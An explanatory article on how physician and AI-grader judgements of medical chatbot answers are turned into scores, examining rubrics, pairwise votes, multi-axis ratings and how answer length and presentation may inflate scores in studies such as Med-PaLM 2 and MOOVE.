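# Rubric-based and length-controlled grading of medical AI answers by physicians

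## How a physician's judgement becomes a score, and where length and confidence get in

Language models now answer health questions for patients and doctors, usually in free text that runs from a few lines to a page. Researchers and companies ask physicians to grade these answers, then turn the grades into scores that rank the models. Physicians, like other readers, tend to trust text that is long, fluent, neatly laid out and confident, so part of a model's score may reflect how its answers are presented. Several grading protocols try to prevent this effect or correct for it afterwards.

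Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark because each question has one correct letter, which a computer can check. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of flaws in medical benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method), reports that medical evaluation is moving away from these tests and towards open answers to realistic clinical situations. Open answers are much harder to mark. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) explains that correct answers can differ in wording, order and detail, and that an answer can mix right statements with wrong ones. A program that compares the text with a reference answer will often get the mark wrong. Judging which differences matter to the patient usually takes a physician, whose time is expensive. Many projects therefore give some or all of the marking to an AI grader, a language model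 that replaces the physician in scoring an answer or deciding whether it meets a stated requirement.

### One question and two answers

An invented example shows how the protocols handle the same material. A 58-year-old man writes that he has had a tight pain in the middle of his chest for twenty minutes and that it is spreading to his left arm. He asks what to do.

The short answer has about 30 words and makes three correct points: call an ambulance now, do not drive to the hospital yourself, and sit down and rest until the crew arrives. The long answer has about 200 words. It opens by assuring the reader that they can rely completely on what follows, then makes the same three points and adds six general ones: chest pain has many causes, smoking harms the heart, a balanced diet helps, exercise helps, stress can make symptoms worse, and everyone should have regular check-ups. The six general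 points are true but of no use to a man who may be having a heart attack. Reading them takes time he may not have, so the long answer deserves no extra credit.

### Three ways of collecting the judgement

In a multi-axis rating, a physician scores a whole answer on several general scales, such as accuracy, completeness and possible harm. Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, had three orthopaedic surgeons grade 130 answers about hip replacement this way, using a four-point scale for accuracy and a five-point scale for comprehensiveness. On those scales, both chest-pain answers could get 4 for accuracy. For comprehensiveness, a surgeon might well give the short answer 3 and the long one 5, for totals of 7 and 9 out of 9. The difference depends on whether the surgeon takes "comprehensive" to mean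 covering what this patient needs, in which case both answers deserve a 5, or covering a lot, in which case the padding raises the score.

General scales allow that kind of difference between raters. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) evaluated an AI system that holds medical consultations. Scales such as clear explanation and attention to the patient's concerns had poor reliability in that study, while narrow items written for individual cases were more reproducible.

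A pairwise vote is simpler. A physician sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Suppose ten physicians vote on the chest-pain pair and seven choose the long answer. Both answers contain the three useful points, so those points cannot explain the preference. The votes do not show whether the seven physicians preferred the long answer for its six additions or for its tone.

Researchers commonly turn pairwise votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each AI model a strength score. The probability that model A beats model B is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), where a and b are their scores, and a computer finds the scores that best fit the recorded votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a public website ranks general chatbots by this method, and Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, applied it to the votes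 of clinicians, who tended to prefer the longer answer. Seven votes against three correspond to a difference in strength of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses a more familiar scale, on which the higher model in a pair 100 points apart should win 64% of the votes when the answers do not differ in style. On that scale, seven votes against three would correspond to a gap of about 147 points, all of which a developer could gain by training a model to pad its answers without improving its medicine.

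A rubric is a list of separate criteria for one question. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. A met criterion adds a stated number of points, or subtracts them if it describes a fault. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark drawn from online consultations in China, each criterion is worth between −20 and +20 points. A language model drafts the criteria and physicians revise them. For HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark that has done most to spread this form of grading in medicine, physicians wrote the criteria themselves. For the man with chest pain, a physician might list three criteria: advice to call an ambulance now (10 points), a warning against driving (6) and advice to rest (4). Both answers then earn 20 points out of 20, with no points for the general advice or the confident opening.

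Whether a rubric stops longer answers from gaining an advantage depends on its criteria. If the physician had added a criterion worth 5 points for mentioning smoking as a risk to the heart, which is reasonable in a medical answer, the long answer would score 25 out of 25 and the short one 20, or 80%. If the physician had instead added a 5-point penalty for surrounding the instruction to call an ambulance with general advice, the long answer would score 15 out of 20 and the short one would keep full marks. *MedRealMM* has something like this penalty. Its rubrics include length limits as criteria because its physicians work on a platform that limits the length of each reply.

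A developer who knows that a rubric exists but cannot see it has a reason to make the model mention everything, because each additional point might match a criterion and won't lower the score unless the rubric includes a penalty for it. Errors, too, lower the score only if the rubric penalizes them. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) stresses that a rubric score shows that an answer meets the listed criteria, not that it is free of clinically important errors. If the long answer had also told the man that chest pain which eases with rest is harmless, the rubric of three criteria would still award it 20 out of 20. A physician who rates the whole answer for accuracy might catch the error.

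### Two routes from length to score

Presentation bias is credit for how an answer reads (its length, fluency, layout and confidence) rather than for its clinical content. One possible sign of it is that longer answers often score higher. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Acute-on-Chronic Pancreatitis*, experts rated longer answers higher, regardless of the expert's seniority. But in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, blinded experts rated longer answers slightly lower for quality (a correlation of −0.24), and length had practically no relation to their accuracy ratings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a link between length and score with AI graders too. On one set of medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 0.59 in its rubric score, even among answers to the same question marked by the same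 grader.

None of these figures measures presentation bias, because length can raise a score in two ways. A longer answer may contain more of what the patient needs, in which case it deserves the higher score. If one of the six additions had told the man to unlock his front door for the ambulance crew, the physician would have been right to value it. Or the longer answer may only look more thorough, and the grader scores it higher for that.

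*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) illustrates how longer answers can score higher because of their content. AI graders marked answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese school examinations. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the grader. But the answers came from two families of models, and although one family wrote 2.3 times as much as the other, their average scores differed by less than 0.01 of full marks. Lin's explanation is that an answer which covers more of the criteria is both longer and better, whereas a habit of writing at length earns nothing. The result cannot be carried over to physicians, because these were school examinations with official answers and no human marked them, but it does show how a correlation that looks like a bias toward length can come mostly from content.

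The clearest evidence for the other route comes from lay readers and older models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, varying how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. The participants then estimated the probability that each answer was right. Longer explanations and firmer wording both raised their confidence, but the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a statement of certainty. Most of these readers lacked expertise in the subjects. A cardiologist reading about chest pain is in a much better position to judge, but how much better has to be tested, and the pancreatitis ratings suggest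 that it may not depend on seniority alone.

### Why the obvious correction takes too much

*Penalizing Length* (2025), a paper on the automatic scoring of translations, defines length bias as the average score that texts of a given length receive minus their true quality. A positive result means that those texts are scored too high. The true quality of an open-ended medical answer is unknown, however, and the best available estimate is a physician's grade, which is the score being checked for bias.

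The researcher can see only the total effect of length. Suppose that, over many questions, an answer 170 words longer than its rival scores 2 points higher on average, with 1.5 of those points given for useful content and 0.5 for appearance. A correction that removes the whole effect of length takes 2 points from every answer that is 170 words longer. In the chest-pain pair, this happens to give the right result, since the 9 becomes a 7 and the answers tie. In the average pair, it removes the 0.5 points given for appearance but also the 1.5 points the longer answer deserved.

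Researchers have tried to separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of the information it contains. One method is to lengthen an answer without adding information and see whether its score rises. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that the rewriting may also change the text's style or fluency, so a higher score may not be due to length alone.

In a more ambitious study, *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to judge AI-written legal work generated at three levels of quality. Pairwise votes favoured the higher-level text 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for scores from expert rubrics, and a vote took less than half as long. But the higher-level text was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, which weakens the case for votes. To test the effect of length, the researchers took 300 of the judgements involving a top-level text and had the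 model rewrite the weaker text to be longer than the top-level one, which they left unchanged. The top-level text's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To interpret the drop, Yang and colleagues assume that length helps the longer text exactly as much as it hurts the shorter one. The win rate is then 0.5 + Q + L before the change and 0.5 + Q − L after it, where L is the part that goes with length and Q is everything else. Solving gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original advantage went with length. This estimate is rough, since only 12 lawyers took part and Q's share of the advantage could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. More important, L is not the same as presentation bias. The researchers say that a longer legal text may contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting the weaker text from scratch may also have changed its quality. Reversing which text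 was longer therefore did not show how much of L came from better content.

Correcting for length can also create a bias toward short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Some developers had chosen their reward models' training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the resulting models could score concise wrong answers above correct ones. For the man with chest pain, a grader with this bias would prefer "rest and see how you feel tomorrow" to either of the answers above.

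Each protocol must therefore be judged on how much unearned credit it removes and what new behaviour it rewards. A protocol can do well on one and badly on the other. The rubric of three criteria removes all the unearned credit from the chest-pain pair, but it gives developers a reason to guess at criteria they cannot see. Taking points off for length also removes all of it, but this rewards developers for cutting, and they may cut the warning not to drive along with the advice about diet.

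## Rating whole answers on several scales: from Med-PaLM to 2026

In 2022 researchers at Google drew up a detailed set of scales for medical answers to evaluate Med-PaLM, a language model they had adapted to medicine. Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and its successor, Med-PaLM 2, reached 86.5% in 2023. Neither score shows how well a model answers a patient's written question. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) therefore had physicians rate written answers from both models and from other physicians on twelve scales.

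### Twelve scales and 140 questions

The 140 questions came from three collections of questions that the public asks about health and medicines. The physicians who wrote answers had no time limit, could look things up, and knew they were writing for a lay reader of average reading ability. Raters from a pool of 15 physicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and India worked alone and did not know the source of each answer. Each Med-PaLM 2 answer received three ratings, and each answer from Med-PaLM or a physician received one.

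The table gives the percentage of ratings that fell in the best category of each scale.

| Best category of the scale | Med-PaLM 2 | Med-PaLM | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with medical consensus | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.1 |
| No possible harm | 93.3 | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 95.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Shows understanding of the question | 98.3 | 93.6 | 97.1 |
| Shows recall of knowledge | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.1 |
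| Shows reasoning | 97.4 | 91.4 | 97.1 |
| No sign of misunderstanding | 98.6 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
| No sign of wrong knowledge | 93.3 | 82.9 | 95.0 |
| No sign of wrong reasoning | 96.2 | 88.6 | 96.4 |
| No inaccurate or irrelevant information | 90.0 | 81.4 | 97.1 |
| No important content missing | 88.1 | 85.0 | 87.1 |
| No bias towards particular groups | 97.1 | 99.3 | 97.1 |

None of the differences between Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians reached statistical significance. Most scores were so close to 100% that better answers could hardly score higher, and the sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for the physicians' score on missing content runs from 81.4% to 92.1%, so a one-point lead for Med-PaLM 2 on that scale is too small to show that its answers were better.

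The answers differed far more in length than in score. The median length was 794 characters for Med-PaLM 2, 565.5 for Med-PaLM and 337.5 for the physicians. The longest physician answer had 615 characters, so more than half of Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer than anything a physician wrote. The instructions may explain part of the difference in length, since the prompt told the models to give "useful, complete" answers, while the physicians had a lay reader in mind.

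Med-PaLM 2's longer answers scored almost no better than the physicians' on these scales. Raters found important content missing about equally often (11.9% of ratings for Med-PaLM 2 and 12.9% for the physicians), and they marked Med-PaLM 2 more often for inaccurate or irrelevant information (10.0% against 2.9%, p = 0.076). Raters gave long answers little unearned credit, mainly because they gave almost every answer close to full marks.

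Six lay raters called 64.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers extremely helpful, compared with 17.1% of Med-PaLM's. On the same 140 questions, the physicians had found significant differences between the two models on only three scales. The lay raters used other scales, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

The physicians' agreement with each other, measured by Randolph's kappa, was above 0.8 on ten of the twelve scales, but where faults are rare, a high kappa is weak evidence that physicians find the same ones. Randolph's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from raters who choose every category equally often. On a yes-or-no scale it equals (P − 0.5) / 0.5, where P is the proportion of cases in which two raters agree. Two raters who each mark "no fault" on a random 95% of answers, without reading them, would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), which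 gives a kappa of 0.81. Singhal and colleagues chose this statistic because other agreement statistics are unreliable when faults are rare. The two scales below 0.8 were those for missing content and unnecessary content, where answer length matters most.

### Why the comparison moved to pairs

Because the individual ratings did not clearly distinguish Med-PaLM 2 from the physicians, Singhal and colleagues ran a larger study that compared answers in pairs. For 1,066 questions from the same three collections, physicians saw two answers to the same question side by side and chose one, or declared a tie, on each of nine scales. This kept differences between questions from obscuring differences between answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the raters chose each answer.

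| Scale | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reflects medical consensus | 72.9 | 11.8 | 15.3 |
| Better reading comprehension | 56.9 | 9.6 | 33.5 |
| Better recall of knowledge | 80.1 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| Better reasoning | 73.0 | 8.4 | 18.6 |
| More inaccurate or irrelevant content | 26.6 | 14.1 | 59.4 |
| Omits more important information | 6.3 | 64.0 | 29.7 |
| More demographic bias | 1.3 | 4.3 | 94.3 |
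| Greater extent of possible harm | 6.4 | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| Greater likelihood of possible harm | 6.7 | 44.5 | 48.8 |

Med-PaLM 2 did better on eight of the nine scales. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content, the only scale that directly penalises padding. That result is hard to interpret because physicians give the same mark whether they object to a false statement or a needless paragraph. The gap was widest on recall of knowledge, which raters were to judge by the "mention of a relevant and/or correct fact", and a longer answer has more room for such facts.

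When rated individually, only 12.9% of the physicians' answers lacked important content, but in pairwise comparisons the physician's answer omitted more important information 64.0% of the time. The question sets differ, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but in roughly half of all pairs the physician's answer seems to have been judged worse on omission even though it would have passed on its own. Possible harm shows the same pattern, since 7.1% of physicians' answers were marked as possibly harmful individually and 41.8% were marked as the more harmful of a pair.

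Comparing answers in pairs may correct oversights, because a rater may notice that an answer lacks a fact only when the other answer supplies it. But a rater may also count anything found in only one answer as an omission from the other, so that every added sentence makes the other answer look incomplete. In the chest-pain example, the 30-word answer would then lose on omission because it does not mention diet. The study cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

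Two examples from the paper, both comparing Med-PaLM 2 with Med-PaLM, show that the evidence is mixed. Asked for the best cure for typhoid, Med-PaLM replied in 19 words that there is no cure but that antibiotics can treat it. Med-PaLM 2's longer answer deserved to win. In about 110 words, it named antibiotics as the best treatment and told the reader to finish the course. Asked whether incontinence can be cured, Med-PaLM gave three unremarkable sentences, ending with the point that it depends on the cause and severity. Med-PaLM 2 gave a longer answer that included advice to see a doctor. The physician preferred it on eight of the nine scales, all but bias, and even marked the shorter answer as having more inaccurate or irrelevant content. The missing advice could explain the marks for omission and harm, but not the mark for inaccurate or irrelevant content, which looks more like a general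 impression carried from scale to scale. The eight wins are therefore weaker evidence than eight separate findings would be.

There is also evidence that length did not account for all of Med-PaLM 2's gains. Physicians individually rated both models' answers to 240 questions written to provoke harmful or biased answers. They rated 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers as having a low likelihood of harm, against 79.4% for Med-PaLM. They also found inaccurate or irrelevant information less often in Med-PaLM 2's answers (15.3% against 34.9%), even though its median answer was nearly twice as long. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model in both kinds of evaluation. They add that the best length depends on the situation, and that asking about a patient's history may be better than listing every possible cause.

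### Replies four times as long

The gap in length was wider still in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly drew 195 questions from the Reddit forum AskDocs, each with a reply from a verified physician, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Licensed health professionals read the two replies in random order, without knowing who had written them, then picked the better one and rated both from 1 to 5 for quality and for empathy. Over 585 evaluations, three for each question, they preferred the chatbot's reply 78.6% of the time. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's replies 4 or 5 for quality, against 22.1% of the physicians', according to the abstract as quoted by Healthcare Economist. For empathy the figures were 45.1% and 4.6%.

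Healio's *ChatGPT offers high-quality, empathetic responses to patient messages* (2023) reports that the chatbot's replies had 211 words and the physicians' had 52. With a difference that large, it is impossible to tell what the evaluators were rewarding. A physician's 52-word forum reply probably leaves out things that a patient would want to know, and it also looks curt next to four paragraphs from ChatGPT.

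If evaluators still prefer the chatbot when only the longer physician replies are kept, very short replies cannot be the whole cause. This check would not show how evaluators would choose between replies of equal length, because even a physician reply of twice the average length has only half as many words as the chatbot's. It would also change the mix of questions, since physicians probably write more when a case is complicated, and it would leave the differences in tone and layout unchanged.

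*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with online participants in place of health professionals, and the chatbot's replies again scored higher for quality and empathy. The paper also coded the texts for differences besides length. The chatbot's replies had more praise for seeking help, more structure and fewer signs of hurry, which are features of presentation, but they also had more biomedical information, which is content. Because these differences occurred together, the preference for the chatbot's replies cannot be attributed to presentation or content alone.

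JournalFeed's *ChatGPT vs Physician Message Responses* criticised Ayers and colleagues for evaluating the replies themselves, even with authorship hidden. Hiding it may not be enough, because an evaluator who sees a 52-word reply beside a 211-word one can often guess which the physician wrote. In the repeat study, though, participants gave higher empathy ratings to replies that they believed a physician had written. If health professionals react the same way, a correct guess would have lowered the chatbot's scores.

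ChatGPT's long answers did not always earn good ratings. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, health professionals, mostly physicians, asked difficult questions about drug treatment. Evaluators rated the information in ChatGPT's answers well below that in the physicians' answers, and found factual errors in 3 to 8 times as many of ChatGPT's answers. Raters will mark down an answer when they recognise an error. On everyday questions, both answers may be broadly correct, which leaves raters less to judge besides completeness and manner.

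### A scale that names verbosity

If longer answers score higher on most scales, one remedy is to add a scale that penalises padding. Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*. They started from the Med-PaLM scales and asked three doctors how to simplify them. The doctors suggested merging the scales for missing and unnecessary content into a single criterion, "efficiency", which favours the answer that gives accurate medical knowledge "without omitting important relevant facts or including extraneous information". A doctor reads two answers and chooses one of them, a tie, or neither, without counting omissions or superfluous sentences.

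The doctors hardly agreed on efficiency. Two doctors judged each of four batches of 100 questions, with a different pair of models in each batch. They gave the same verdict on efficiency in 32%, 37%, 26% and 11% of cases, while chance alone would produce 24%, 31%, 25% and 11%. Kappa, here the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the doctors reached, was between 0 and 0.11. Agreement on correctness was also low, with kappa between 0.07 and 0.27. Across all the criteria, most disagreements were between a preference for one answer and a verdict of a tie or "neither", and the doctors seldom preferred opposite answers. They were specialists in radiology and pathology, and physicians who answer patients' questions every day might have agreed more.

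AI graders did no better on efficiency. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and told both graders to ignore length and order. GPT-4o's efficiency verdict changed in 103 of 400 pairs and Claude's in 181, more than on any other criterion.

One problem is that the criterion combines two opposite faults. When one answer leaves out a fact and the other adds a useless paragraph, the doctor has to decide which is worse without a rule. Singhal and colleagues rated the two faults separately, so they could show that Med-PaLM 2 did better on omission and worse on inaccurate or irrelevant content. A merged scale would have hidden this and probably favoured the longer answers, since Med-PaLM 2 led by 58 percentage points on omission and trailed by only 12 on the other scale.

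The benchmark is a weak test of padding because Hosseini and colleagues told every model to answer in at most three sentences. That cap removes most differences in length before a doctor sees the answers, but it also makes it impossible to test whether a model gives a longer explanation when a patient needs one.

A separate scale for concision would avoid the merging problem but would not reliably cancel the points gained by padding. In the chest-pain example, a surgeon who rewards coverage gives the short answer 7 points in total and the long one 9. If the surgeon then gives the short answer 5 out of 5 for concision and the long one 3, both reach 12 and the padding brings no advantage. If the long answer gets a 4, it still wins by 13 to 12. The correction works only when the long answer loses as many points for concision as its extra text gained on the other scales, and nothing in the protocol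 ensures this.

### GPT-5.5 Instant and the physicians

In June 2026, OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it offers to all free users of ChatGPT, with physicians and older models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians wrote responses to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with responses from several models on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and "health decision helpfulness". The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and older models on all five. The model's best result was 89.9%, for instruction following, according to the chart reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*.

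The design improves on that of Ayers and colleagues in one important respect, because these physicians wrote for the comparison and had all the time they wanted, so haste does not explain a thin answer. But in its written account, OpenAI does not report how long the responses were, mention any control for length, or say whether the panel knew who wrote each one. Two years earlier, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) had already controlled for response length in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, in which six oncology physicians evaluated replies to 200 questions.

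The choice of scales also matters, because the five include completeness but no separate scale for irrelevant or excessive text, on which physicians had beaten Med-PaLM 2. A panel member might still mark padding down under communication.

Completeness also showed the widest gap between physicians and a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay* reports that the model scored 88.0% on completeness and the physicians 53.2%. Helpfulness had the next widest gap, at 83.0% against 50.8%. The article attributes these figures to HealthBench Professional, a rubric benchmark, though both categories are among the five that OpenAI's panel used in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives physician-written responses an overall score of 43.7 on that benchmark. The model's large lead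 on completeness could come from credit for length or from real omissions by the physicians.

In OpenAI's comparison, physicians also recorded specific failures. GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed a warning sign or a need for referral, and less often failed to ask for context it needed. Those are clinical faults that a physician can check for without judging the whole answer, so the newsletter AI-Rx goes somewhat too far in arguing that the comparison probably measures the quality of communication and not clinical reasoning. Length could still play some part, since a response that lists many warning signs is less likely to miss the one that matters, but the longer list still helps a patient who has that sign.

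The difference in length between the responses is unknown, but other work suggests that chatbots still write longer answers than physicians. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini 100 questions that physicians had answered on a telehealth website. The physicians' answers averaged 194 words, ChatGPT's 477 and Gemini's 889. If the responses that OpenAI's panel read differed in length by a similar amount, its ratings reflect both better medicine and longer text in unknown proportions, as the 2023 ratings did.

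## Clinicians' votes compared with their own safety ratings: the MOOVE study

MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) is an online platform on which clinicians grade language models. The same clinician chooses the better of two answers overall and rates how safe and accurate each one is. Comparing the choice with the ratings helps show what clinicians' preferences reward. Elhassan and colleagues used MOOVE data to make this comparison and concluded that clinicians' votes are not a reliable guide to safety.

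More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries cast 26,804 votes on answers from 13 models, without knowing which model had written each answer. The 9,236 questions come from 76 specialties and have a median length of 46 words. Clinicians also rated answers on several scales from −2 to +2, where −2 means dangerous or seriously misleading, −1 means notable problems and +2 means a strong answer. Elhassan and colleagues count −1 and −2 as failures and focus on the harmlessness and accuracy scales. In an earlier version of the study, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues reached the same conclusion from 18,685 votes.

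These judgements matter for training as well as for ranking. At CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, 241 clinicians wrote more than 3,700 case descriptions for MOOVE and contributed over 12,500 evaluations. The hospital used them to assess a medical model and to align it, or train it towards the answers clinicians wanted. Hartley, one of the study's authors, has described offering participants a chatbot adapted to their preferences in return for their work. If clinicians reward length, models trained on their preferences may learn to write longer answers.

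### Contradictions and ties

For each vote, Elhassan and colleagues subtract the clinician's safety rating of the rejected answer from their safety rating of the chosen one. The safety contradiction rate is the share of votes in which this difference is negative, meaning the clinician chose the answer they rated lower. The safety non-informativeness rate is the share in which the difference is negative or zero.

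Suppose a physician votes for the long chest-pain answer. If she rated both answers +2 for harmlessness, her vote counts as non-informative on that scale. If she rated the long one only +1 because the padding might delay the call for an ambulance, her vote contradicts her ratings and adds to both rates.

The researchers calculated the rates on the 5,168 votes that had the necessary ratings, about a fifth of the total. They do not list the percentage of ties separately, but it equals the non-informativeness rate minus the contradiction rate.

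| Scale | Chosen answer rated higher | Tie | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 |
| Accuracy | 61.0 | 36.9 | 2.1 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7 | 41.3 | 4.0 |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5 | 39.1 | 2.4 |

Clinicians rarely voted for an answer that they had rated as less safe. When their harmlessness ratings differed, they chose the higher-rated answer 93% of the time, and when their accuracy ratings differed, they did so 97% of the time. The paper reports that 39% to 46% of votes carry "no positive safety signal" on a given scale, but in almost all of these the clinician had rated the two answers equally on that scale.

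Ties are common on a scale with only five steps, especially when the questions are easy. Clinicians recorded a failure of accuracy or harmlessness in only 3.6% of reproductive health answers and 0.5% of endocrinology answers. Two sound answers to an easy question will often both get +2, leaving no safety difference for the vote to reflect. A high "no better" rate therefore does not show that clinicians ignored safety.

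In 19.8% of the 5,168 votes, or about 1,020, however, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety scales. Something else decided these votes, so presentation bias could have affected them most. Some clinicians may have chosen the answer that looked more thorough, and others the one that explained the treatment better. Elhassan and colleagues do not report how often the longer answer won among these votes, which would help show how much length matters when safety does not settle the choice.

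*Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, includes an example of how hard it can be to classify the reasons. An AI grader compared two answers to an emergency radiologist who asked how to scan an unstable 18-year-old after a bicycle accident. The grader rated both answers harmless and consistent with guidelines. It slightly preferred one for its technical detail and its references to the hospital's own scanners, and also praised that answer's table. Details about the local equipment are useful content if they are true, but nothing in the verdict suggests that the grader checked them. The table is partly layout, though it may also help a radiologist in a hurry.

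### What predicts a vote

To find out what drives the votes, Elhassan and colleagues fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of an outcome from a set of features. For answers A and B, each feature enters as the difference between them, such as A's accuracy rating minus B's. The regression finds the weights w that best predict the recorded votes:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))

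where d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences. The researchers ran the regression separately on three groups of features and then on all of them together. To measure how well each one predicts the votes, they used McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 1 − ℓ/ℓ₀. Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the fitted model (the logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual votes) and ℓ₀ is the log-likelihood of a model with no features. A value of 0 means that the features do not help at all, and 1 means perfect prediction.

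| Features | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity rating and completeness rating | 0.588 |
| Refusing to answer, urging the reader to seek care | 0.0002 |
| All features | 0.731 |

Surface features predict the votes only slightly better than the safety ratings do, although the paper's heading for this result is "Surface features outweigh safety signal". Because every pair enters the regression in both orders, the model with no features gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. A pseudo-R² of R therefore means that the fitted model gives the actual winners a geometric mean probability of 0.5^(1−R). This probability is 73% for the two safety ratings, 75% for length, clarity and completeness, and 83% for everything together. The surface group also has one more feature than the safety group, and the researchers give no margin of error for either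 group's figure.

The two groups also overlap heavily. Their separate pseudo-R² values add up to 1.139, while all the features together reach 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.143. Either group alone could account for the remaining 0.408. Elhassan and colleagues convert the separate values into shares of 48.3% for safety and 51.6% for surface, which they advise reading descriptively, but these shares don't show the overlap. Clinicians mostly voted for answers they had rated higher on both groups of scales. Perhaps those answers were better in every respect, or perhaps a good general impression raised all the ratings at once, as may have happened with Med-PaLM 2's answer on incontinence.

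More seriously, completeness is partly clinical content. Gringras, a physician at Harvard's school of public health, argues that safety benchmarks overlook the harm a model does by leaving out what the user needed to hear. His benchmark, IatroBench, scores harm by omission separately from harm by commission across sixty clinical scenarios. If an answer to the man with chest pain left out the warning not to drive, a physician would be right to rate it less complete and vote against it. The MOOVE regression would count that vote as evidence that surface features influence votes. The two groups differ by only 0.037, so moving completeness to the safety group could easily reverse their order.

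Clarity is also partly a matter of safety, since a patient who misunderstands an instruction may come to harm. Length is the only feature in the group that a computer can measure without a clinician's opinion, and the paper reports no separate pseudo-R² for it. The 0.588 is therefore not an estimate of presentation bias. It is not an upper limit on that bias either, because a confident tone may also have raised the accuracy ratings.

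Elhassan and colleagues repeated the analysis within each specialty group that had at least 100 votes. Surface features had the larger share in all six groups, from 54.1% in internal medicine to 66.4% in urology. The researchers take this as confirmation that expert knowledge does not keep clinicians from being swayed by fluent text. But the same objection about completeness applies in every specialty, and the study had no comparison group of non-experts, so it cannot show how much expertise helps.

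### Longer answers won more votes, but did they fail more?

Winning answers were longer than losing ones. The researchers describe this as a bias towards verbosity, although some of the extra length may have been useful content. They also compare failure rates for short and long answers. Short answers failed on harmlessness in 22.6% of ratings and long ones in 49.7%. For accuracy, the rates were 24.1% and 49.6%.

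A vote compares two answers to the same question, while these failure rates combine answers to different questions, so the results don't establish that clinicians prefer the kind of answer that is more likely to do harm. Hard cases probably lead models to write more and also to make more mistakes. Harmlessness failures rose from 22.0% on shorter questions to 36.9% on longer ones, and in infectious diseases the mean harmlessness rating fell from 1.58 on questions of up to 57 words to −0.19 on those above 114. The study does not compare how often the longer and shorter answers within each pair failed, which is the comparison needed here.

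The tables are also inconsistent. Short answers fail on harmlessness 22.6% of the time and long ones 49.7%, so the overall failure rate must lie between those two numbers. But the highest rate among the 12 models whose results the paper lists individually is 18.0%. The abstract mentions 13 models, but the missing one could explain the gap only if it received a large share of the ratings and failed very often. More likely, the two tables use different data or definitions. Until the discrepancy is explained, the contrast between short and long answers is weak evidence.

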